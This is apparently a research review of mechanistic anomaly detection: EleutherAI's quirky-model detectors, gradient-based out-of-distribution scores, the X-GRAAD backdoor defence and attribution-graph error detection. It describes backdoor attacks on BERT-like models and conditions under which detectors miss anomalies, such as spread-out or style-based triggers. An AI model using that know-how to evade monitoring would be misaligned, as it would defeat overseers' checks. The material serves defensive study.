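A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The detector in the table counts the features that are active on a test input but were never active on the trusted set. This calculation is very different from a Mahalanobis distance, but it succeeded and failed in the same cases. Its average on Llama was 0.737, compared with 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance. A normalizing flow, which learns a reversible transformation of the activations into a simpler distribution, also averaged 0.737 when EleutherAI applied the Mahalanobis distance to its output. Using the flow's own probabilities as the score gave only 0.581.

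So describing the activations differently mattered little, whereas measuring effects changed which cases were easy. Johnston and colleagues also found a number of combinations of model, dataset and layer where activation-based detectors were at chance and effect-based ones were modestly above it. The reverse was much less common, even though effect-based detectors were worse overall.

These correlations are between AUROCs, not between scores on individual inputs. Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.8 on the same dataset may miss the same Bob-like prompts or entirely different ones. The correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 therefore show that the activation-based detectors tend to do worse on the same datasets and layers, which is weaker than the paper's suggestion that they end up "drawing the same distinctions". The correlation of 0.60 makes it plausible that effects could catch anomalies that activations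 miss, but confirming this would require comparing their scores on individual inputs. Concatenating the features did not improve the average.

### Adversarial images

EleutherAI also ran a small exploratory test on two image classifiers, one standard and one robust. The robust classifier had been trained to resist adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong label.

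| Features, with the Mahalanobis distance | Standard classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | AUROC around 0.8, depending on the layer | No better than chance |
| Effects of resetting principal components | Varied greatly between layers | Slightly better than chance at most layers |

Effects also picked up something that activations missed on the robust classifier, but the advantage was marginal. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* calls adversarial examples relatively easy to detect with standard techniques, but this holds only for the standard classifier. EleutherAI did not test attacks designed to fool both the classifier and the detector, so even the 0.8 may not hold against an attacker who knows about the detector.

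### The end of the project and a later test

After the Llama results, EleutherAI called its findings discouraging and gave mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority. Llama's weaker quirks explained some but not all of the failures, and EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice and that these methods would not reliably detect. It was open to returning to the subject if someone found a compelling and substantially new approach. Johnston and colleagues were slightly more positive in the paper. They thought simple detectors might be useful as weak signals where the stakes are low, but found none that worked across all models and tasks.

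Keenan and colleagues later applied a different kind of attribution, influence functions, to a quirky model. They used these to measure how far the model's behaviour on two inputs depends on the same parameters. With a trusted set of Alice examples, their offline detector identified Bob examples on the addition task with an AUROC of 1.0. When they mapped the inputs so that those with similar influence patterns were close together, the inputs grouped first by the answer, "True" or "False", and then by the name.

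This result provides little evidence about whether influence functions succeed where component effects failed. Keenan and colleagues used the original names, Alice and Bob, and test questions no harder than the trusted ones. Addition was also an easy task. Even in EleutherAI's harder version, the Mahalanobis distance on activations scored 1.000 on both Mistral and Llama without access to the test batch. A more informative test would use Sentiment or Population on Llama, where the model had learned the quirk and most of EleutherAI's detectors scored close to chance.

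## Explanations for the uneven results

EleutherAI and Johnston et al. discuss four possible reasons for these results: the balance of answers shifted between the trusted and test sets, some models barely learned the quirk, the two ways of answering lay close together in activation space, and the scoring rules were too simple. Their data also suggest three explanations they do not propose. The detectors may have measured the wrong components, merging features may have obscured the useful ones, and the estimated effects may have been inaccurate.

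### A shift in the balance of answers

In SciQ, the correct answers were nearly all "true" in the trusted set and nearly all "false" in the test set. In Population, all the easy Alice-like examples were "true" and none of the hard ones were, because the hard ones are the smallest cities. Mallen and colleagues had left Population out of their detection results because its easy examples all had the same answer.

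Johnston and colleagues suggest that the shift may have contributed to the failure on SciQ. The scores on questions where the two rules disagree support this more specifically. On those questions the Alice-like answer is nearly always "false" and the Bob-like answer "true", while the trusted examples are nearly all "true". A detector that mainly responds to the answer would therefore treat the Bob-like input as the normal one, and its AUROC would fall below 0.5. EleutherAI's tables for Mistral show this on SciQ but not on Population:

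| Detector | SciQ, same answer | SciQ, different answers | Population, same answer | Population, different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.519 | 0.419 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Effects of mean ablation, Mahalanobis | 0.427 | 0.348 | 0.892 | 0.971 |
| Probe shift with principal components, LOF, layers concatenated | 0.587 | 0.079 | 0.681 | 0.881 |

A score of 0.079 is a nearly perfect ranking in the wrong direction. By the same reasoning, rankings should reverse on Population, where the Bob-like input gives the familiar "Yes", but the effect-based detectors did better there when the answers differed. So a near-total shift does not always make a detector fail. Such a shift also cannot explain why Population was easy on Mistral but close to chance on Llama, since both models answered the same questions. Rankings were also reversed on Sentiment, which did not have an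 extreme shift.

An experimenter could test whether the shift explains the result by creating it in a dataset where detection works. On Addition, for example, they could remove every "False" from the trusted set and every "True" from the normal test examples. If the AUROC then fell from about 1 to below 0.5 on questions where the rules disagree, the shift alone would be enough to produce the pattern on SciQ. EleutherAI reports no such experiment.

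### Weak quirks

A detector has little to find if the model answers in much the same way under every name. To measure how much the name matters, EleutherAI put each question to the model under both kinds of name and computed the loss against both sets of labels. (The loss is low when the model gives the label a high probability.) Let $\ell_{AB}$ be the average loss on Alice-like prompts against Bob's labels, and so on. The two differences

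$$q_A = \ell_{AB} - \ell_{AA}, \qquad q_B = \ell_{BA} - \ell_{BB}$$

are both positive if the model favours the right set of labels under each kind of name. Johnston and colleagues define quirkiness as the average of the two, whereas EleutherAI's second post uses the smaller one.

Whether a model appears to have learned the quirk can depend on whether $q_A$ and $q_B$ are averaged or the minimum is used. If $q_A$ is 1.5 and $q_B$ is −0.3, the average is 0.6, which looks like a clear quirk. The minimum is −0.3, because the model still leans towards the correct answers under Bob-like names. Llama leaned towards the correct answers more than Mistral did. Judged by the minimum, Llama failed to learn the quirk on SciQ, NLI and Hemisphere.

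Those are three of the five non-arithmetic datasets on which detection failed with Llama, and across all of Llama's datasets, quirkiness correlated significantly with detection. Llama was also less confident than Mistral on the non-arithmetic questions, while Mistral was more often confidently wrong. The original quirky models also fit the pattern, since Mallen and colleagues report near-perfect detection on almost every dataset where the models' behaviour differed strongly between Alice and Bob.

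The main evidence against this explanation is Llama on Sentiment, where the model was clearly quirky but the Mahalanobis distance on its activations scored only 0.541. Mistral on Modular addition showed the opposite pattern, with low quirkiness and almost perfect detection. The correlation was also weaker for Mistral than for Llama. Llama's arithmetic models were both quirkier and easier to monitor, so part of its correlation may come from something about arithmetic other than quirkiness.

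Comparing checkpoints of one model on one dataset would remove that confound. These models learned to answer correctly before they learned to treat the names differently, so quirkiness should rise during training while the questions stay the same. If detection improved as quirkiness rose, weak quirks would be a cause of failed detection and not just correlated with it. According to EleutherAI, training Llama for longer probably would not strengthen its quirks, because EleutherAI had already kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data. A different fine-tuning method might strengthen them.

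### Little separation between the two ways of answering

EleutherAI also asked how far apart the activations under the two kinds of name were. Its measure for each layer is

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}.$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like test prompts. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of both groups together, and its trace, $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$, is the total variance over all directions. An $S$ of 0.01 means the squared distance between the two averages is 1% of the total variance.

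This measure predicted the performance of the Mahalanobis distance on activations very well. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that did well with $S$ below about 0.01, and few that did badly with $S$ above about 0.1. SciQ was the notable exception to the upper threshold. Llama's activations were less separated than Mistral's, which fits Llama's lower scores.

An idealized calculation gives similar thresholds. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent activations, each with variance 1 within either group, and normal test inputs have the same distribution as the trusted ones.

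| $S$ | Gap between the averages, in standard deviations | AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance | AUROC of the best linear classifier, given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.0 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 6.4 | 0.63 | over 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 20 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the agreement is only rough. But the last column shows that the two groups can be well separated even when $S$ is low. At 0.01, a classifier given the right direction could separate them almost perfectly. The Mahalanobis distance does badly because it adds up variation from thousands of other directions.

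Low separation is a partly circular explanation, because a detector that measures distance from normal activations will do worse when anomalous activations are closer to normal ones. It also does not explain the results for effects, since EleutherAI measured separation only for activations. On NLI with Mistral, detection worked well with effects but was barely better than chance with activations.

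It is also of little use to a defender, because computing $\mu_{\text{Bob}}$ requires knowing which inputs are anomalous. EleutherAI looked for a substitute in the model's outputs but found only weak relationships. The variance of the output logits, which needs no labels, accounted for 21% of the variation in separation across models and datasets. The difference between Alice-like and Bob-like outputs accounted for 18%, so a model can behave quite differently under the two kinds of name even when its activations show little separation.

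A classifier trained with labels would show whether the two groups overlap in the failed cases. Training it on some of the names and testing it on the others would prevent it from succeeding by memorizing names. If it failed too, that layer would contain no easily usable signal, whereas if it succeeded, the problem would lie in the scoring rule.

### Components that the detectors did not measure

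The reported effect-based detectors used only attention heads. To see whether other components mattered, EleutherAI took pairs of prompts that differed only in the name, replaced activations from the Alice-like prompt with those from the Bob-like one, and used edge attribution patching to estimate the effect of every connection. On several datasets, the connection from MLP 30 to MLP 31, in the last two of the model's 32 layers, appeared to play a large part in switching between the two behaviours. EleutherAI published the ten strongest connections for NLI, Population and Hemisphere.

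EleutherAI does not claim that its detectors failed because they left out this connection, and there are good reasons to doubt that explanation. Effects of attention heads scored 0.908 on NLI and 0.927 on Population with Mistral, so leaving out the connection did not prevent detection on two of the three datasets for which EleutherAI published this score. Also, only attention heads move information between token positions, so if the model reads the name early in the prompt and answers at the end, some head must carry information about the name. The effects of those heads could reveal the switch even if an MLP acts on that information later.

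The finding rests on gradient estimates, and EleutherAI reports no exact measurement of the connection's effect. Even a large estimated effect would not show that the connection determines which of the two rules the network follows, because earlier layers might determine this and the connection might only transmit the result.

Adding MLP effects to the detector would test whether the choice of components explains the uneven results. That explanation would be much stronger if the MLPs raised the scores on Sentiment, where head effects failed on Mistral. One mean-ablation effect per MLP would raise the number of features from 32 to 33 per layer, and the backward pass already supplies the gradients. EleutherAI also planned to try effects along connections, though it had "no strong reason" to expect them to be a great choice of features. Neither its second post nor the paper gives results for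 this.

### Structure that the scoring rules missed

EleutherAI plotted the features using their top principal components and using UMAP, which places points in two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together. It concluded from these plots that attribution patching might benefit from more sophisticated scoring.

The clearest case is the effects of layer 1 on Population. Along the top principal component, the anomalous examples varied far more than the normal ones but did not form a separate group. In the UMAP projection, they formed a separate group with an odd, two-spiked shape. EleutherAI suggests that ablating a head this early may remove the information that the name is Bob-like, and that the spikes may reflect the size of Bob's errors, but it did not check either idea. It was surprised that the local outlier factor did not do better here, since this score, like UMAP, depends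 on each point's neighbours.

With probe shift, the same structure appeared in every layer EleutherAI plotted. Even on Sentiment, the plots showed a small cluster of anomalous examples away from the trusted data, yet probe shift scored about 0.4 on that dataset with either online rule.

These plots are weaker evidence than they look. The colours show a reader which cluster is anomalous, but an online detector has no anomalous points for comparison. UMAP also does not preserve distances, so a clear gap in the plot may be small in the original feature space. The plots can also miss structure. On Sentiment, neither method separated normal from anomalous activations at layer 16, and the separation at layer 28 was slight, yet the quantum entropy score reached 0.975 using all the layers and the unlabelled test batch.

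That large gain over the online distance is the best evidence for this explanation. It does not show that the explanation holds for effects, whose offline scores were no better on average than their best online ones. The explanation also does not account for Llama's result on Population, where quantum entropy on activations scored only 0.538.

A useful experiment would be to train a classifier on labelled effects, again testing it on separate names. On Sentiment with Mistral, the combined-layer LOF score for mean-ablation effects was 0.434. If a classifier reached 0.95 on those effects, that would show that the scoring rule had missed a strong signal, whereas a result near 0.5 would suggest that the effects contained little signal.

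### Features that drowned each other out

Activations and effects often succeeded on different datasets, so combining them should have helped. The table gives EleutherAI's Mahalanobis results for Mistral from merging them into one vector and from averaging their scores:

| Dataset | Activations | Effects | Both in one vector | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.908 | 0.468 | 0.909 |
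| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.666 | 0.997 | 0.851 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.815 | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.876 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.404 | 0.586 | 0.435 |
| Average of nine datasets | 0.871 | 0.790 | 0.850 | 0.830 |

The single vector mostly performs like activations, and the averaged scores mostly perform like effects. Neither combination beats activations alone on average. Choosing the better of the two original detectors for each dataset would give 0.909, but a defender would need labelled anomalies to know which to choose.

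EleutherAI does not explain the single vector's result, but a likely reason is that a layer has 4,096 activations and only 32 effects. Suppose all the features are independent and only the effects carry a signal, with an AUROC of 0.91 on their own. Adding 4,096 uninformative activations would lower the AUROC to about 0.56. The imbalance does no harm on Hemisphere because the activations carry the stronger signal there.

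However, the scores for single layers do not fit this explanation. On NLI, the combined vector scored 0.794 on average across single layers, close to the 0.828 for effects alone, and fell to 0.468 only when EleutherAI combined the layers. EleutherAI took activations from "various internal layers", so some layers' vectors may have contained no activations. Most single-layer scores would then depend on effects alone, but the layers with thousands of activations would have far larger distances and could determine the combined score.

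The averaged scores may resemble the effect scores because the more variable score dominates an average. An effect is a change in activation multiplied by a gradient, so effects may occasionally take extreme values, which would make their distances vary widely. However, the published tables do not include the spread of either score.

Merging activations with probe shift failed in a different way, by reversing the ranking on Addition. The merged vector averaged 0.243 over single layers, although activations alone averaged 0.900 and probe shift 0.940. Irrelevant features should only pull a score towards 0.5. One possible cause of the reversal is a badly estimated covariance matrix, since the datasets were small compared with the number of dimensions, as Johnston and colleagues mention in connection with another detector.

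One could test the dimension explanation by reducing each layer's activations to their top 32 principal components before merging them with the 32 effects, and dividing each layer's score by its spread on held-out trusted data before combining layers. If NLI then stayed near 0.9 and Hemisphere near 1, the earlier failures came from the weighting. This would help explain why the combinations failed, but not why each kind of feature failed on its own.

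### Errors in the estimated effects

The detectors used gradient estimates instead of exact ablations, and these estimates can be far off, for example because of saturation. Neither EleutherAI nor Johnston and colleagues report comparing the two as features for an anomaly detector, and nobody else appears to have done so.

The nearest case is *LLMScan* (Zhang, Goh and colleagues, 2024), which builds a detector from exact effects. The detector skips each layer of a language model in turn and records the change in the logit of the first output token. It also replaces each input token in turn and summarizes the resulting changes in attention with five statistics. A classifier trained on these numbers detected lies, toxic responses, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and backdoors, with an average AUROC above 0.98. Exact effects can therefore carry a strong signal,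 but the classifier learned from labelled examples of misbehaviour, and the baselines did not include a version with estimated effects.

Studies of attribution patching itself give mixed results. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) is the most relevant because it tested mean replacement of single heads in Llama 3.1 70B. It reports a correlation of 0.983 between estimated and exact effects, but only 0.60 between their rankings. The estimates identified the most important heads well but ordered the rest poorly. This could matter for a detector because the Mahalanobis distance rescales every feature, giving heads with small effects as much weight as those with large effects.

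Accuracy can also vary greatly between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in two robot-control models and found a correlation of 0.946 in one and 0.089 in the other. In GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching underestimated one head's effect by a factor of 4.4, ranking it 27th instead of 7th.

These comparisons are across heads or layers, but a detector needs the estimate for a given head to rise and fall with that head's true effect from one prompt to the next. If attribution patching underestimated a head's effect by the same factor on every prompt, the Mahalanobis distance would not change.

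Some evidence also counts against approximation error as a general explanation. Estimated effects worked well on most Mistral datasets. On Llama, both effects and activations failed on Population, even though activations involve no approximation. Exact effects would also have problems, because other components can compensate for an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes such compensation even in a model trained without dropout.

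A direct test would compute exact mean-ablation effects, fit the same detectors to them and compare the AUROCs. Covering every head in Mistral 7B would take 1,025 runs per prompt, or about two million for 2,000 prompts. Testing only one layer would reduce the total to 66,000. The experimenter must replace each head's activation before the attention layer mixes the heads together. A natural way to code the ablation is to overwrite a slice of the layer's final output, but Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows that this does not ablate any individual head.

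### Ranking the explanations

EleutherAI does not rank these explanations. On the evidence so far, a reasonable order is:

1. **Little separation in the activations.** It predicts success and failure across both models and most datasets and layers. It is also the best candidate for Llama on Population, where the model had learned the quirk and even access to the test batch did not help. But it leaves open why the separation was small.
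2. **Weak quirks.** They give a simple reason for three of Llama's five non-arithmetic failures, though the evidence is a correlation with clear exceptions.
3. **Simple scoring rules.** The large offline gains on Sentiment and NLI with Mistral show that the online distance missed information in the activations. There is much less evidence that the same is true of effects.
4. **The shift in answers.** It fits the reversed rankings on SciQ closely, but Population is a strong counterexample.
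5. **Merging.** The results clearly show that the combinations failed, but the cause is uncertain and the explanation covers only combined detectors.
6. **Unmeasured components.** The support is one estimated connection, and detection from attention heads worked on two of the datasets where it appeared.
7. **Errors in the estimates.** Such errors are well documented elsewhere, but no experiment links them to a detector's failure.

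## Gradient size, token attributions and attribution graphs as signals

The detectors discussed so far estimate one component's effect by multiplying a gradient by a change in activation. Other gradient-based methods record only the gradient's size, find the input words that dominate an answer, or map how a model's features influence one another. Each has scored well on at least one test, but some of those scores came from measuring something simpler than a mechanism.

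### GradNorm and the last layer

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduced GradNorm, a score based on gradient size. It was designed for out-of-distribution detection, the task of detecting that an image belongs to none of the classes a classifier was trained on. For each image, GradNorm averages the classifier's loss over all possible labels and takes the gradient of this average with respect to the weights. The score is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Huang and colleagues expected images from the training classes to score higher, because the classifier's output on them is further from uniform, so a low score marks an image as out-of-distribution.

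The gradient of a linear layer has a simple form. Suppose the layer computes $z = Wx$, and let $\delta_j$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the output $z_j$. The weight $W_{ji}$ affects only $z_j$, and raising it by a small amount raises $z_j$ by $x_i$ times that amount. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ji}} = \delta_j x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta\, x^\top.$$

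The matrix $\delta x^\top$ is called the outer product of $\delta$ and $x$. It contains every product of an entry of one with an entry of the other, so the sum of its absolute values splits into two factors:

$$\sum_{j,i} |\delta_j x_i| = \Big(\sum_i |x_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_j |\delta_j|\Big).$$

In the last layer, $x$ contains the features from which the classifier computes its logits $z$. With $C$ classes, GradNorm's loss is $\log\sum_c e^{z_c} - \frac{1}{C}\sum_c z_c$. Its derivative with respect to $z_j$ is $p_j - 1/C$, where $p_j$ is the probability the classifier gives class $j$. The score is therefore

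$$\text{GradNorm} = \Big(\sum_i |x_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_j \big|p_j - \tfrac{1}{C}\big|\Big),$$

or the size of the features times the distance of the output from uniform.

Suppose an image has features (2, −1) and the classifier gives four classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Then $\delta$ is (0.45, −0.15, −0.15, −0.15). The gradients are 0.9, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.3 for the weights on the first feature, and −0.45, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 for those on the second. Their absolute values add up to 2.7, which is the sum of the absolute values of the features (3) times that of $\delta$ (0.9).

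An image with features (0, 3) and probabilities of 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 also scores 2.7, although the classifier used a different feature and chose a different class. A last-layer norm can't distinguish these two cases. If a checkerboard trigger makes a classifier answer "airplane" with ordinary confidence and features of ordinary size, the GradNorm score will be ordinary too.

### How much the gradient contributes

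Huang and colleagues originally tested GradNorm on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using unfamiliar images from four other datasets. GradNorm had an average AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.827 for the best output-based score and 0.620 for the Mahalanobis distance on features. It was still far from reliable, because a threshold that accepted 95% of the ImageNet photographs also accepted 55% of the unfamiliar images. Its AUROC fell in larger models, from 0.846 to 0.789 when the researchers made the same type of network three times as wide.

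Each factor scored lower on its own, feature size at 0.747 and distance from uniform at 0.817. Their product therefore combines useful information, but both factors can be computed from a forward pass alone. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the gradient was necessary by comparing GradNorm with scores that need no backward pass. One of these was the energy score, the logarithm of $\sum_c e^{z_c}$, which is high when some logits are large.

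| Score | Average AUROC, pairs of small datasets | Average AUROC, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| Distance from uniform alone | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| Energy alone | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| Feature size × energy | 0.896 | 0.879 |

On the small datasets of digits and simple objects, the output alone was enough. On ImageNet, feature size helped, but multiplying it by energy worked better than multiplying it by GradNorm's output term. A different measure of feature size raised the ImageNet figure to 0.917, but Igoe and colleagues chose that measure using the test data.

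The usual explanation for such scores is that novel images should produce larger gradients because the network has not yet learned the features they require. An earlier gradient method was based on this expectation, while GradNorm is based on the opposite one. If the explanation is right, gradients from the whole network should be more informative than those from the last layer. Igoe and colleagues designed a score to test this and found the reverse, with an AUROC of 0.787 for the whole network and 0.925 for the last layer. Huang and colleagues had seen the same pattern with GradNorm, which scored 0.811 with all parameters.

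*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) puts GradNorm's original lead in context. The benchmark collected results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet under common rules, and no method won on every dataset. It also included images of familiar objects with an altered appearance, such as blurred photographs, which a detector should accept. These images were a significant challenge for all current methods. The change from easy to hard questions poses a similar difficulty in the quirky-model tests.

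The critique is strongest for last-layer norms. The outer-product identity holds for any linear layer, but in earlier layers $\delta$ depends on how all the later layers use the output. Its size can therefore carry information about how the network reaches its answer that isn't in the layer's own activations. A transformer also applies the same weights at every token, so its weight gradient is a sum of outer products, one per token, and the norm of that sum generally doesn't split into two factors.

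### Gradient size on quirky models

EleutherAI tested gradient size as a signal in the language model Mistral 7B, recording only the norm of the logit difference's gradient with respect to each attention head's activation. A scoring rule then compares these norms with those from the trusted set, so unlike GradNorm, the method doesn't assume whether anomalies have large or small gradients.

In theory, these features have an advantage over estimated effects. In the toy model with output $S = gu + (1-g)v$, the gradient is $g$ with respect to the correct computation $u$ and $1-g$ with respect to the shortcut $v$, so the sizes are (1, 0) for an Alice-like name and (0, 1) for a Bob-like one, whatever the answer. Because the sizes do not flip sign between "Yes" and "No" or depend on a replacement value, a trusted set dominated by one answer should do no harm.

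The results did not support this. With the offline quantum entropy score, gradient sizes averaged 0.688 over ten datasets, while the effects of resetting principal components averaged 0.840 and did better on every dataset.

| Dataset | All questions | Same answer for Alice and Bob | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 0.889 | 0.867 | 0.985 |
| Addition | 0.874 | 0.984 | 0.866 |
| Multiplication | 0.826 | 0.816 | 0.875 |
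| Hemisphere | 0.817 | 0.805 | 0.909 |
| Population | 0.798 | 0.742 | 0.896 |
| Squaring | 0.761 | 0.719 | 0.805 |
| Subtraction | 0.592 | 0.695 | 0.646 |
| Modular addition | 0.501 | 0.508 | 0.496 |
| Sentiment | 0.486 | 0.556 | 0.391 |
| SciQ | 0.341 | 0.437 | 0.270 |

NLI is the only dataset on which gradient sizes beat activations offline, by 0.889 to 0.814. Effects also did unusually well there, and the gradient alone may explain part of their success. This is some evidence that the later layers process the heads' outputs differently under Bob-like names.

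The toy model's prediction fails most clearly on SciQ. Nearly all its trusted answers are "true", which should not matter for gradient size, yet the ranking was reversed, possibly because a real gradient reflects more than a switch. For example, normalization layers divide the residual stream by its size, so a larger stream tends to shrink the gradients of everything that feeds into it. If that size varies with the answer or the difficulty of the question, the feature will vary too.

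Taking the norm also discards the gradient's direction. Gradients of (0.4, 0.2) and (−0.4, −0.2) have the same norm, but the same change in activation would have opposite effects in the two cases. Scores based on the agreement between gradients keep this information.

As with other features, combining the layers sometimes hid a useful signal. On Sentiment, the last layer alone reached 0.800, compared with 0.486 for all the layers together, but a defender would have needed labelled anomalies to know which layer to use.

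### Looking for one dominant token

A gradient with respect to the input shows which words the output is most sensitive to. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) uses this in X-GRAAD, a defence for BERT and similar models, which read a whole text at once and classify it. The defence is based on the premise that a backdoor trigger tends to receive much of the model's attention and to have a large gradient, overriding the words around it.

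Let $a_k$ be the total attention that token $k$ receives from all the tokens in the text, averaged over every head and layer. Each token has attention weights that add up to 1, so the average of $a_k$ over a text is always 1. Let $g_k$ be the norm of the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the input. With $\bar g$ for the average of $g_k$ over the text, the anomaly score is

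$$\psi = \max_k\; (a_k - 1)\,\frac{g_k}{\bar g}.$$

If $\psi$ exceeds a threshold, the defence randomly inserts or replaces one or two characters in the most suspicious tokens and runs the model again. For most models, Das and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on clean validation texts, which should flag about 5% of clean inputs. For ALBERT, whose scores were less spread out, they used the 65th percentile, which would flag about 35%. That rate is acceptable only because a small spelling change rarely alters the classification.

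They tested three attacks: BadNets, which mixes triggered texts with false labels into the training data; RIPPLES, which changes the weights to strengthen the backdoor; and LWS, which learns word substitutions to use as triggers. The experiments used rare strings such as "cf" and "tq" as triggers, and covered two sets of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDb) and one of news articles (AG's News). This gave nine combinations of attack and dataset for each model. The table gives the highest share of triggered texts that the model assigned to the attacker's class with the defence in place.

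| Model | Highest attack success | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0% | All nine combinations |
| DistilBERT | 9.0% | BadNets, IMDb |
| ALBERT | 20.1% | LWS, SST-2 |
| RoBERTa | 26.9% | LWS, AG's News |
| DeBERTa | 48.5% | BadNets, AG's News |

Clean accuracy usually changed little, but in ALBERT's worst case it was 81.5%, about ten points lower than with most other defences. In tests on AG's News with BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT, combining attention and gradients let fewer attacks succeed than using either alone.

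These figures measure the performance of the whole defence, including the spelling changes, rather than the AUROC of $\psi$, so they aren't directly comparable with the quirky-model results. The triggers are also unusual as text, so a detector might not need the model's internals. ONION, an older defence, deletes words that make a text improbable under a language model. In DeBERTa's worst case, it cut attack success to 3.9%, compared with 48.5% for X-GRAAD. But for the same attack on RoBERTa with SST-2, ONION left the success rate at 100%, while X-GRAAD reduced it to 1.8%. Internal signals can therefore catch triggers that a check of the text misses, though not consistently.

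X-GRAAD suits short triggers because $\psi$ depends on a single token. Suppose a text has 20 tokens, and a trigger adds a fixed amount of attention and gradient, which may fall on one token or on several:

| Tokens sharing the trigger's influence | Attention each receives | Gradient norm of each, relative to the average | Score $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7.3 | 36.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

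The formula compares each token only with the others in the same text, so the score is zero when the influence is spread evenly over the whole text, however strong the backdoor is. A trigger consisting of a writing style or sentence structure could come close to this case. Das and colleagues explicitly assume short triggers made of rare words, arguing that people would easily notice longer ones. That reason applies less well to a style, which need not contain any odd words.

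They did test three short phrases as triggers on BERT. The defence cut attack success from 100% to 1.2% for "the silver quill", from 100% to 5.8% for "a crimson echo", and from 83% to 2.2% for "james bond". In each case the poisoned model relied mainly on one word, such as "crimson" or "bond", which let the defence detect the phrase. A multi-word trigger's influence can therefore be concentrated in one word, but they didn't test a trigger whose influence was spread across several.

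X-GRAAD comes closer than GradNorm to measuring a mechanism, because it locates the part of the input on which the answer depends. But its definition of an anomaly is fixed in advance. It uses clean texts only to set the threshold, not to learn which words normally matter, so it could flag a review that legitimately depends on the single word "dreadful". In a quirky model, the name determines which rule the model uses in both Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, so a dominant name would not show which rule was in use.

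### Classifying attribution graphs

A graph of effects can describe a much larger part of the computation. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used such graphs to detect mistakes in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method, circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV), has four stages:

1. Replace each MLP layer with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the layer's output using a few active features from a large dictionary. Here each dictionary has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at a time.
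2. At the end of each reasoning step, trace influence back from the model's output to build an attribution graph. The nodes are input tokens, active features and possible output tokens, and the edges carry the estimated influence of one node on another.
3. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges that account for most of the influence, about 80%, and summarize it as a list of numbers. These include the number of active features, their average and maximum activations, the uncertainty of the output, the density of the graph and the length of the shortest path from input to output.
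4. Train a classifier on these numbers to separate correct steps from incorrect ones.

The tests used Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. For the first two, Zhao and colleagues kept a label only when a larger language model and a program agreed on it. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model and checked a subset by hand. The baselines included output-based scores and probes trained on the model's activations.

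| AUROC | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRV | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| Best baseline | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Better of two activation probes | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |

The comparison with the probes is the most relevant because both methods learned from labelled steps. Errors were much easier to detect from the graph summaries than from the average activations. Part of this difference may be because the graphs covered the whole network, while each probe used only one layer.

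Some of the numbers in the summary are also simpler quantities than effects. Removing the graph-shape features lowered the arithmetic AUROC only from 0.925 to 0.909. Removing the activation and influence statistics lowered it to 0.883, and removing the overall counts and the output's uncertainty lowered it to 0.896. Zhao and colleagues did not report a version with only the influence values, so it is unclear how much of the result depends on them.

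Individual cases give better evidence of a link to the mechanism. When asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model multiplied too early and got 98 in its second step. CRV flagged that step, and the graph contained a highly active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. After the experimenters set this feature to zero, the model added first and reached the correct answer, 147. In another case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature. But these are two chosen examples, and the graphs describe a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, which may not compute everything as the original does.

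Even the best result would produce many false alarms. To catch 95% of the arithmetic errors, CRV had to flag 37% of the correct steps, and only 1.2% of the steps in the dataset were wrong. In 10,000 such steps, it would catch 114 of the 120 errors but also flag about 3,660 correct steps, so only about 3% of the flagged steps would be errors. Zhao and colleagues consider the method too computationally intensive for routine use and present it mainly as a research tool.

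An anomaly detector could not use CRV as it stands, because the classifier learns from labelled errors, which a defender does not have. Labels from one task did not reliably help with another either:

| Training data | AUROC on Boolean | AUROC on arithmetic | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
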